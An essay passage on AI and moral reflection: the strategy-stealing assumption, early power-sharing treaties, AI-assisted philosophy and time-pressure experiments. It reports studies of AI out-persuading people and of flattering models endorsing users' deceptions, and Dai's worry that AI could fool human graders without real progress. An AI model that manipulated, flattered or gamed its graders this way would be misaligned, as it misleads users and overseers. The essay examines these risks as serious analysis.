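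Christiano wants moral deliberation to stay slow, because the moral changes that people know and trust have come from talking, refining norms gradually and raising new generations. Asked by a commenter about timing, he said he had imagined ten years or more, perhaps a generation, and that even this might be unrealistic. This is far shorter than the long reflection, but nobody would have to stop competing. Because competition would continue, the proposal does little for the firm's possibly conscious workers, whose labour would be part of it.

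### The strategy-stealing assumption

Owners can decide later only if they lose little by waiting. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) sets out the premise this requires, which is that whatever strategy an AI with alien goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use a matching one to gain about as much flexible influence. The name comes from a proof in game theory. In some symmetrical games, if the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

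Suppose AI systems serving people start with 99% of the world's resources, and a rival system whose only goal is to fill space with copies of itself starts with 1%. The rival builds factories because they help it make copies, but factories are just as useful to people who have not made up their minds. If this assumption holds, people will still have about 99% when they finish deliberating.

However, a small handicap would compound. If two groups start out equal and one doubles its resources every year while the other's grow by 90%, the slower group's share falls from half to 37% after ten years and 18% after thirty. Such a handicap could arise if AI that does what people intend costs more to build or run than AI that doesn't. It could also arise because people need food and a habitable planet, which a rival system could do without.

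Dai's main objection in the comments was that an AI built to stay under its owner's control will go along with the owner's mistakes about how to get what they want, so it will do worse than a rival with no owner. One such mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy, and people can't copy a strategy they don't understand.

Christiano replied that the owner would ask the AI to gain influence that she could use later, and to make sure she stayed in control of it, rather than give orders like "start a car company." Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writings described systems that learn much narrower preferences, such as the user wanting an appointment on Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow preferences to argue that the AI would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano answered that he had meant what the user would prefer on reflection,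 and that the narrow systems were only a step in training a more capable one.

An AI that acts on what its owner would conclude after long thought has to predict the result of the deliberation it is supposed to give her time for. If it acts only on what she says now, she has to understand the competition well enough to give sensible orders. Asking the AI to gain flexible influence avoids both problems when the choice is between buying chips and buying land, but not when the AI could gain influence by threatening a city, because her values apply to the means as well as the ends.

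Christiano conceded other weaknesses. A rival that cares only about the distant future could gain a one-time advantage over the many people who care less about it. Dai thought a single such loss might mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Christiano worried more that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. That would be worse than dropping out of the competition, because the AI would use their resources to pursue its own goals.

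Experiments with recent systems suggest that a more capable AI delegate gets better results. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models trade their belongings for them, without human involvement once trading began. Researchers ran the market four times, and in two runs each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

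The people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model, 11 preferred Haiku's results. The participants were colleagues trading small items such as ping-pong balls, so the result may not carry over to states. But an owner who is busy deliberating is even less likely to notice that her share is shrinking.

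A better model may also get its owner a worse deal. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers using the more capable GPT-5.2 earned $2,059 per deal, while those using GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349, because GPT-5.2 agreed to terms that left more for the seller. Strategy-stealing needs a delegate that keeps its owner's share even when the other side is greedy, although many people would like AI to be fair in the way GPT-5.2 was.

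Alice must also be able to take charge again when she has finished thinking. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making after delegating it, which requires retaining the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. After a generation of delegation, perhaps few would know how to run a company or an army, and people would depend on their AI systems even to find out what they owned.

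### Persuasion gets through

Even a perfect AI delegate can't protect its owner's deliberation from competition if rivals can manipulate the owner directly. Alice and Bob have to talk, because each knows things the other doesn't and they have a disagreement to settle. But talking also lets each manipulate the other, by filtering the facts or playing on fears. If Alice can change what Bob wants, his loyal AI will spend his resources on her goals.

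Christiano, who credits Dai with much of this worry, doesn't think aligned AI solves it. Persuasion also brings back the time pressure, because if quicker minds can manipulate slower ones, Alice and Bob each have a reason to enhance themselves quickly or to rely on AI advisers they don't yet have grounds to trust.

The danger is less hypothetical than when Christiano wrote in 2021. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and coached elite debaters. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, then had a text conversation with an AI or a human. The researchers offered the best human persuaders large cash incentives and time to prepare, but AI was still more persuasive.

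AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, and that combining persuasion strategies raised the effect to 19.7 points. The effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Prompting the AI to give information about the issue worked relatively well for changing opinions, but had no such advantage for changing behaviour. So a rule limiting AI to true and relevant statements might not stop it from getting people to sign something. The participants were taking a paid survey, and other people may not sit through such conversations. But people deliberating about the future of the world would presumably talk a great deal.

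Christiano considers letting Alice and Bob think separately, perhaps for a very long time. They would learn nothing from each other while apart, and when they met again neither could be sure the other hadn't turned hostile. They might have to share records of their histories, or each live for a while in a new community that the other had reason to trust. One commenter imagined small groups whose members trust one another and think well together but can't pass on their insights because outsiders suspect manipulation.

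Rivals could instead agree early not to manipulate each other. Dai remarked that in a sane civilisation many people would already be studying how to define manipulation and enforce such agreements, and that almost nobody was. The rules would also disadvantage some groups more than others. A ban on political advertising hurts people with money, and a ban on shouting hurts people whose views are most persuasive when shouted, so both groups have a reason to use their advantages before the rules take effect. Christiano expected all this to be messy and did not think deliberation could be completely separated from competition.

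### Competition as a check on bad thinking

Complete decoupling might not be desirable, because competition currently weeds out some bad thinking. Christiano finds removing this check scary. He imagines an Alice who never wants to think about what her resources are for, a Bob whose community argues so badly that it reaches insane conclusions, and a Charlie who is careless enough to build something dangerous sooner or later. Today all three would tend to lose out to more sensible people. With decoupling, they would keep their shares of the future and could spend them on projects that nobody really likes.

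*Memetic Capture* (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole cultures. Beliefs and practices have historically depended on the people who carry them, which has weakly constrained the most destructive ones. An AI that kept a community rich and safe whatever its members believed would remove that constraint.

Dai suspects that deliberation has progressed as far as it has only because of competition. He argues that the intellectual norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered and to match European living standards. Without such pressure, norms of reasoning might drift at random, as fashions in clothing do, since people hold beliefs partly to signal loyalty or intelligence. He also asks what would motivate people to argue well once AI had taken over the competition for status, careers and allies that drives much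 argument now.

Christiano saw this as a difference of degree. The optimistic view is that a few people go wrong and competition removes them, while the pessimistic view is that nearly everyone goes wrong and progress is possible only because competition keeps selecting the exceptions. He knew of little evidence that societies decline permanently, and doubted that secure property and a high standard of living would make this more likely. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence that such decline is permanent. He pointed to decline around him, including someone he had trusted with much of his money who now feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a covid vaccine. Such anecdotes show that intelligent people can come to believe bad ideas, but not how long those ideas last.

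Dai and Christiano also gave rough estimates, though neither derived his from data. Dai thought that failures of deliberation would lose well over half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss and do little about most of the second, so on his figures keeping competition as a check would save only around 5% of the future's value. On Dai's figures it might save far more. Christiano still rated the problem as comparable in importance to AI alignment, and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.

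Dai's history is more convincing for factual beliefs than for moral ones. A state that is wrong about chemistry makes bad gunpowder and loses battles, but wrongly assuming that animals don't matter makes meat cheaper to produce. Competition corrects a moral error only when the error also makes people weaker or poorer, so it is least useful for questions such as what people owe to an AI workforce.

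Much also depends on who competes with whom. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models people who use AI either to replace their own skills or to complement them. When individuals compete in one well-mixed population, only replacement survives, although it reduces variety and slows the whole population's learning. If the population is divided into groups and selection also acts on the groups, complementary use can win. This fits Christiano's hope that people could give up war but keep some kinds of safe competition, such as states competing to be good places to live.

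### Agreements that have to come early

Alice and Bob also have a problem of timing. They begin their talks when neither knows who will end up stronger, and they talk at a human pace while their AI systems compete at full speed. Alice may have clearly won long before they agree on anything. At the start, both would gladly have promised to treat the loser with respect, but by then Alice no longer needs the promise. If they rush to agree before the winner is clear, they may accept terms they would not have chosen with more time.

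Christiano describes his remedies for this as pretty weird. Alice and Bob could quickly agree just not to look at who is winning until they have reached a fuller agreement. Or, long afterwards, Alice could simulate a world in which Bob had won, so carefully that she couldn't rule out being in a simulation herself, run by Bob to decide how kindly to treat her.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) proposes making some binding agreements early. Some bargains are possible only while the outcome is unknown, just as a homeowner can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes. Waiting until people are wiser would rule these bargains out.

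In its main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will then control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each state cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so the utility of *r* units is log₁₀ *r*. Winning therefore has a utility of 4 and losing a utility of 0, and going from 10 units to 100 is as great an improvement as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

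For a state with a chance *p* of winning, the expected utility of having no deal is

*p* × 4 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 4*p*

A guaranteed amount *r* is exactly as good as this gamble when log₁₀ *r* = 4*p*, which gives

*r* = 10^(4*p*)

At even odds the gamble is therefore worth 10², or 100 units. An even split would give each state 5,000, fifty times as much.

A state with better odds of winning will demand a larger share. An even split gives each state 5,000 units, which has a utility of about 3.70. The gamble has an expected utility of 4*p*, where *p* is the state's chance of winning, so the state prefers the split only if *p* is at most about 0.92. Its rival's chance is 1 − *p*, so the rival prefers the split only if *p* is at least about 0.08. Both prefer an even split when *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range some deal is still possible, but the favourite will insist on more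 than half. The table shows the least each side would accept.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's minimum | Rival's minimum | Surplus left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The surplus shrinks, on average, as news comes in. Suppose the favourite's chance is now 80%, which leaves a surplus of 8,409. If next year's news is equally likely to move that chance to 70% or 90%, the surplus would become 9,353 or 6,016, an average of about 7,685. The two sides can therefore expect to have less to share if they wait, even when one is already well ahead.

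MacAskill and Moorhouse had made the same case more briefly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that states would value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources above a 20% chance of getting everything. With logarithmic utility, a 20% chance of 10,000 units is worth only about as much as 6 guaranteed units, while a guaranteed 20% share is 2,000 units.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that utility is logarithmic in resources. If utility rises with the square root of resources instead, the even gamble is worth 2,550 units, and both sides prefer an even split only when *p* is between about 0.3 and 0.7. For a state that values every unit equally, perhaps because it wants to spread its ideology over as many star systems as possible, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the even split. The deal appeals to governments that mainly want to be safe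 and comfortable, but a state like this has no reason to sign it.

The sides also have to agree roughly on the odds. If each believes it has a 95% chance of winning, each will demand at least 6,310 units, and their combined demand of 12,619 will exceed the 10,000 available. Rivals in a race are often overconfident, so this could easily happen.

Some early deals depend on moral uncertainty instead. In one of Forethought's examples, Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that the best future is the one with the most total welfare, in which case each unit of resources would do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. Each starts with 50 units. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if that view is correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it isn't. Her expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and his expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4. Once deliberation has settled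 the question, one of them will have no reason to trade. They would also need an arbiter, possibly an AI, to say when it was settled.

### Whether the winner would keep its word

A winner that holds 10,000 units has an obvious reason to break a promise to give half of them away. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies the similar problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. Sanctions or a ruined reputation might not deter a state that has become far more powerful than all the others, which the paper calls the power shift problem. Leaders also get replaced, and those who stay may want different things once domination is within reach. Paying a large sum up front to show good faith doesn't help either, because a state that plans to betray its rivals gains even more from being believed.

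They find escrow more promising, with a third party holding assets that the state loses if it breaks its word. But in Forethought's example, a winner that cheats ends up with 10,000 units instead of 5,000, so deterring it would take a deposit of more than 5,000, and it owns only 10 when it signs. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy. The United States could also keep many of its AI chips in another country, use them remotely and lose them if it attacked. It might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to attack the host country and its original target at the same time.

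Forethought considers several other arrangements. The two powers could grow in step, so that neither gets far enough ahead for a single betrayal to be decisive. They could put AI systems in charge of retaliation, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to police the treaty. Each side would need to verify what the other's systems were built to do. A treaty could also cover only the resources likely to matter in the next 20 years, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years. But both sides might then race for a stronger position before it came up for renewal. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

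A deal can be worth signing even if it may fail. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning without a deal. If a broken deal returns both sides to that gamble, any chance that the deal holds makes signing the better choice. But a state that trusts the deal may lower its guard. If its chance of winning after a betrayal is only 10%, signing is better than gambling only if the deal has at least about a 49% chance of holding.

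### Signing before anyone has thought

Even a perfectly enforced deal could bind people to terms they would have rejected after more thought. Forethought says children may not sign long-term employment contracts for a similar reason. It also cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little money, and a few insiders became enormously rich. People who sign away a claim to the stars may understand its value no better, and they may be unable to earn back what they lost if AI does most of the work.

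To limit such mistakes, Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal, including clauses that cancel it if it proves to have been foolish given what people knew at the time, and capping the share of their future resources that individuals may stake at perhaps 10%. Early deals could also settle only who owns what, leaving owners to decide later what to do with it. This would preserve most of the deliberation that decoupling is meant to protect.

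Still, Christiano would probably be uneasy about the commitments that a power-sharing deal needs. Among the avoidable ways deliberation could fail, he worries most that people will be able to lock in a poor view, and he is most inclined to respond by restricting some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible, which are the kind such a deal relies on. Patell and Guest likewise warn that a technique for making every future generation of AI systems respect national sovereignty could be used to make them respect something malicious.

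Replies to Forethought's summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, proposed more radical bargains. One reader wanted the two powers to jointly build a single superintelligence that would be aligned to "the good" and would also handle enforcement. Another replied that if they trusted each other enough for that, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do it safely. The joint system would need an account of the good early on, which would defeat much of the purpose of decoupling. An agreement not to build would leave time for deliberation, but it requires the kind of truce that Christiano hoped to do without.

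A treaty that splits everything between two states would also leave nothing for other countries, future people or any AI systems that turn out to matter morally. But at even odds each state would accept anything above 100 units, so they could take 2,000 each and leave 6,000 unassigned until people had worked out who else had a claim.

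## The case for using AI to speed up moral reflection

Working out who else has a claim to those resources might take generations, but AI systems could do much of the thinking. If AI can fit a century of science into a decade, it may be able to speed up moral inquiry just as much. Reflection would then keep up with technology without anyone having to stop the race or wait for it to finish.

Philosophy needs no physical experiments, as the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?*, so it may even have an advantage over most sciences. Some philosophers already find AI helpful. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, MacAskill said that ChatGPT is absurdly useful for analytic philosophy.

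*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also lists fascism and Maoism among the last century's moral and political ideas. People learned what was wrong with them largely by seeing what they did to the countries that tried them. A faster supply of arguments would not have produced that evidence any sooner, so moral inquiry may have to wait for some experiments.

### Finding, testing and accepting arguments

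For a moral view to change the world, somebody has to think of the arguments for it, others have to test them, and enough people have to accept the result. AI could help at each stage, but probably not equally.

During its three weeks, the firm with possibly conscious workers could have an AI system check its ethicists' arguments for gaps and hidden assumptions. Its chief executive could ask an AI system for advice. An AI mediator could look for a position that staff, customers and even the rival firm would accept. Or the firm could hand the whole question to an AI system and do whatever it recommended.

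| Use of AI | What it mainly speeds up | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Checking arguments | Testing | Agreeing on what makes an argument good |
| Advising decision-makers | Finding arguments they would have missed | Persuading everyone else |
| Mediating group deliberation | Acceptance within the group | Finding out whether the group is right |
| Delegating philosophy to AI | Finding and testing arguments | Persuading people to let AI decide |

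*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI mediation. It tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group each wrote an opinion on a social or political question. The system drafted a statement that the whole group might endorse, then revised it in response to their criticisms. The 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups often moved towards a shared view. The experiment showed that AI can help people agree, but people can agree on something immoral, as a group of slave owners might.

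Acceptance may well be the slowest stage. Suppose a moral change normally takes 30 years: ten to find the arguments, ten to test them and ten for people to accept the conclusion. Suppose AI then makes finding arguments 100 times faster and testing them ten times faster, but acceptance only 1.5 times faster, because people still have to read, argue and get used to the idea. The change would now take about 7.8 years. If technology had sped up tenfold, moral change would still fall behind, and making the first two stages instantaneous would save only another 1.1 years.

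There is some historical support for this. In 1790 the Marquis de Condorcet published a case for giving women the full rights of citizens, but French women did not get the vote until 1944. A better argument might have shortened the wait a little, but many of the men who ignored Condorcet had an interest in doing so.

People would also have to decide whether to trust the AI. One reader of *Can AI do philosophy?* predicted that a superintelligence will tell us there are no objective moral facts, and that philosophers will refuse to accept it. The philosophers might be right to refuse if they couldn't check the claim. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build and test AI tools for reasoning, negotiation and advice before an intelligence explosion starts. This seems sensible, since people in the middle of a crisis can't learn which advisers deserve their trust.

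### Questions without a test

*Philosophical competence* is the ability to make progress on questions that have no agreed method or test of correctness. In 2026, Forethought interviewed Dai about whether AI's philosophical competence is bound to lag dangerously behind its skill at coding, mathematics and science. Dai has warned for years that it could. Developers train AI on huge amounts of data or with feedback that is fast and easy to get, and philosophy offers neither. Developers also don't understand *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, well enough to know what to train for.

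Mathematics shows how much it helps to be able to test an AI's answers. In November 2026 an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. Nobody had to trust the AI's mathematical judgement, because Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, certified the proof (Scott Aaronson, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, 2026).

Forecasts take time to check, but events eventually settle them. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). But no program can verify that it is wrong to delete a copy that asks to keep running, and no later event will settle the question.

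A test for correct answers helps people decide what to believe and gives developers something to train on. In mathematics, developers can reward a model for every proof that the proof checker Lean accepts, but in ethics they mostly have to reward whatever human graders like.

Suppose graders pick the best of many AI-written arguments, and each score is the sum of the argument's real quality and its persuasive power. If the two vary independently and have the same standard deviation, then on standard statistical assumptions about half of the winner's lead over the average score comes from real quality. If the standard deviation of persuasive power is three times as large, the share falls to a tenth, and training on the scores would mostly make the AI more persuasive.

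Dai fears that AI could therefore slow philosophy down in absolute terms. AI might become better at inventing plausible arguments, or at persuading people that their bad ideas are good, than at finding the truth. Philosophers would then spend their time refuting convincing but mistaken ideas.

More computing power may not fix this. James Tillman writes in Forethought's *ForeWord* (November 2026) that some models now keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they typically did in training. He thinks this probably works best in fields like mathematics, where partial progress is easy to recognise. It could spread to other fields as AI gets better at detecting small differences in quality, though someone would have to confirm that those differences were real.

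Even honest and capable AI could produce more philosophy than people can use. Dai pictures a debate as a tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies, which grows exponentially. If every argument drew five replies, the tenth level would contain nearly ten million arguments. Reading them at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 56 years. Philosophers who have read the same part of the tree also often reach different conclusions. People would be very tempted to skip the reading and let AI tell them the conclusion.

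He has also raised the more hopeful possibility that AI could speed up philosophy and strategy far more than science, because they don't have to wait for experiments. He was not sure what would follow from this. Both ideas could be true, since AI could produce philosophy very quickly while nobody, including the AI, was very good at telling which of it was correct.

AI companies do not seem to be preparing much for this problem. Dai compares them to a firm trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. He knew of only one professional philosopher on their staff, Amanda Askell at Anthropic. A philosopher who works on AI safety knew of at least a few philosophers at Anthropic, which weakens the comparison, but that is still very few people for a great deal of work.

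### Plans for handing philosophy to AI

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. He gives roughly 60% odds that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. He ranks current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. He argues that people can solve some philosophical puzzles even though evolution never selected them for it, so AI designed specifically to think clearly might do better.

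One of his proposals is an "escalating ladder". It relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce:

1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions.
2. Developers use the grades to train systems that reason somewhat better than the philosophers.
3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after that.

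If the graders at each level can recognise work better than their own, competence keeps rising. But if they partly reward persuasiveness, each generation also learns to persuade and passes its preferences to the next. In a Forethought podcast episode with Adelstein, Moorhouse doubted that this kind of self-evaluation works well enough. They also discussed the opposite failure, in which people reject any moral conclusion they find weird and so lock in something mediocre. Many of Aristotle's contemporaries, for example, would have found abolishing slavery weird.

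Adelstein thinks a plan by Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, is arguably the most promising. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that follow different rules of reasoning, for instance about how much to trust intuitions or how strongly to prefer simple theories. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting. Then they would put unsettled philosophical questions to whichever system did best.

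Testing AI systems on questions with checkable answers would at least weed out bad reasoners. But two systems could forecast elections equally well and still disagree about whether a thousand nearly identical copies count as a thousand minds, and their scores would give no reason to prefer either answer. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best for ethics, and that getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

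He would also trust answers that several different methods agree on. Agreement is good evidence if the methods tend to make different mistakes, but AI systems trained on much the same human writing may share its errors.

His case is much stronger when he compares AI with the people who would otherwise decide. An AI adviser can be better than a hurried executive without solving ethics, and he thinks AI will probably come closer to the right answers than humans, even if it never reaches them. In an essay for Forethought, he adds that reflective AI systems would be less likely to make horrendous moral errors. That may be enough to justify asking an AI before launching the possibly conscious workers. It is a weaker reason to let an AI decide what happens to the galaxies, because that choice would be permanent and doing better than today's leaders is a low standard.

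### What Dai and MacAskill disagree about

Dai and MacAskill argued about this in the comments on MacAskill's post *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). The post urged effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, to work on neglected problems such as AI's character and welfare. Dai replied that at least one of these problems probably has no acceptable solution without a long pause.

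MacAskill objected to treating the problems as either solved or unsolved. He would rather ask how much good each bit of effort does. He favours slowing down, especially pausing once AI reaches human level, when it could help with the thinking. But he thinks the first few months of extra time are worth the most. If the value of time grows logarithmically, stretching an intelligence explosion from six months to a year does as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier. He suspects that the value of extra time falls off even faster.

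He also wanted developers to train AI to work on these problems months earlier than it otherwise would, and important decision-makers to listen to the results. Dai thought this could backfire badly. Only human judgement can currently measure progress, and it may be easier for AI to fool human judges than to make real progress. In that case, decision-makers might be right not to trust the results.

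Dai also disputed the claim about time, because a good future may require people to solve several problems and not just one. His illustration uses the formula

*f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10)

We can write *f*(*x*) for the chance of solving one problem after a pause of *x* years. This chance is 50% with no pause, and every ten years of pause halves the remaining chance of failure. If the future depends on four such problems, the chance of solving them all is *f*(*x*)⁴.

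| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 87.5% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, the second decade adds only half as much as the first, but with four problems it adds slightly more than the first. So a short pause may be much less useful than MacAskill thinks, if success requires solving all the problems.

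The formula does not show when to pause. If good AI advice doubled the rate of progress, a ten-year pause with that advice would produce as much progress as twenty years without it, raising the chance of solving all four problems from 32% to 59%. If AI mainly produced persuasive mistakes, the earlier pause would be better. Dai and MacAskill's disagreement about timing therefore depends heavily on how philosophically competent AI will be by the time it reaches human level.

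Other people in these discussions held stronger views than MacAskill. One thought that a pause would plausibly do ten times as much good if it came when AI could already help significantly. Dai asked why there could be only one pause, since an early one could set a precedent for later ones and people could use it to make AI better at philosophy before relying on its help.

Another participant, who agreed with Dai that a pause was the best course, asked MacAskill which of several positions he held. One was that people should hand the philosophical questions to AI entirely, because today's Claude already has better philosophical reasoning and better values than the US president or Elon Musk. MacAskill had earlier called it reckless to hand moral questions over to AI, and in this exchange he asked only for leaders who listen to it. Dai wondered what answers about philosophy Musk was getting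 from Grok, his own company's model, since different people could get very different answers from AI systems.

The same participant asked what Dai would do if no pause came and he had a billion dollars to spend on AI labour. Dai said that good strategic advice might then matter more than philosophical competence. He would ask a strategically competent AI what he should be asking it. Leaders might not think to ask that, or might not believe the answer, so he would also want the AI to help persuade them. But an AI that is good at persuading leaders could presumably get them to accept foolish advice as well.

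### Studies of AI's moral advice

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 moral dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. But when breaking a moral rule would bring better results, the models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did.

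A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. Such a model might answer "no" when the firm asks whether to launch its workers, and also when the firm asks whether to hold the launch back. A third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit, found both biases again. They probably came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, because versions without that training did not show them in the same way.

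People nonetheless think highly of AI's moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans rate answers to 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. On average, participants rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

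Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and current ones may well be more consistent. Still, the studies suggest that people can admire an adviser whose answers depend on how the question is worded, and someone who asks only once would not notice the inconsistency.

The wording problem also suggests a partial test for moral advice, which is whether the model contradicts itself. Developers can check this without knowing the right answer to a dilemma, so they could train models to be consistent much as they train them on proofs. This would remove some errors, but a model could pass the test and still be consistently wrong, for example by always ranking human convenience above animal suffering.

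### Whether anyone would buy wise advice

Even if developers could build a wise adviser, they would need a reason to sell it instead of an agreeable one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, including in some cases where the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

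In two experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a flattering model made people more certain that they were in the right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Yet they rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its models to please these participants would therefore have made the models more flattering.

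Executives have more at stake than people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel, and they pay for unwelcome advice when ignoring it would cost them money. A forecaster who always predicts record sales will lose the client when the goods don't sell. Competition can therefore reward honest advice about markets, engineering and perhaps strategy.

Moral advice is different because the buyer may never find out that it was wrong. One adviser might tell the firm that its workers may be suffering and it should delay, while another says the evidence is too weak to justify a delay. The firm can't check either claim, but it knows that the second answer is worth a month of sales and that its rival can buy the same answer.

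An AI company that sells moral advice to the firms it judges would have an incentive to tell them what they want to hear. Credit-rating agencies were in a similar position before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. MacAskill counted highly partisan AI advisers, which reinforce whatever their users already believe, among the bad outcomes that people could start working to prevent now.

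Some buyers would still want wise advice. An executive may want to do right, or may expect a court or the public to examine the decision later. A firm could also commit itself by naming its adviser before hearing the advice and promising to publish it. But a firm that voluntarily does this accepts a disadvantage that its rival avoids, just as it would by pausing.

A regulator could instead choose one adviser for both firms and make them split the cost, so that neither could pick an adviser for giving convenient answers. But the regulator would need a way to tell which adviser was wise, and a government that wanted its own AI industry to win might prefer an agreeable one too.

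## Whether haste makes moral judgement worse

A rule that makes both firms wait for advice gives people more time, as would a pause or a treaty. The extra time is worth having only if people judge moral questions better when they have longer to think. Ord and Dai largely assume that they do, while some critics of a long delay expect the opposite. Experiments can test this over seconds and minutes. For longer periods, the evidence is mainly historical and harder to interpret.

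### Dilemmas against the clock

Psychologists usually study the question with dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. Accepting the killing because of its results is the *utilitarian* answer, and refusing it because of rules or rights is the *deontological* one. According to one influential theory, refusal is people's first, emotional reaction, and they need time to override it.

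Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested the effect of time pressure on the moral judgements of 67 psychology students in Basel. Each student considered ten dilemmas, such as whether to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat to keep it afloat. Half of them had at most eight seconds to answer once the question appeared, and the rest had to wait three minutes before answering. In the three dilemmas that involved using force on an innocent person to save others, the hurried students said "no" 52% of the time and the others 31%. Time made no significant difference in the other seven. In a second experiment, Suter and Hertwig told 80 students either to answer quickly or to take as long as they liked, and the corresponding figures were 50% and 32%.

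Another group spent the three minutes on a distraction and then answered by intuition. They said "no" 31% of the time, the same rate as the students who had deliberated. Suter and Hertwig suggest that people may keep working on a dilemma unconsciously. But perhaps the instruction to hurry caused the extra refusals, and conscious deliberation had no effect.

Other experiments have not found the same pattern. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, about 1,100 people answered either under time pressure or after a forced delay. Those under time pressure gave slightly more utilitarian answers, but the difference was not significant. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, found a larger shift in the same direction among 119 Japanese women students.

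| Share of utilitarian answers | People | Quick | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suter and Hertwig, first experiment, three hardest dilemmas | 67 | 48% | 69% |
| Suter and Hertwig, second experiment, same dilemmas | 80 | 50% | 68% |
| *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* | 1,102 | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | 119 | 52.9% | 43.7% |

*The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* describes another large experiment, with time limits of 10 or 35 seconds. Hurrying had no significant effect on how people judged hypothetical cases or on the moral values they said they held.

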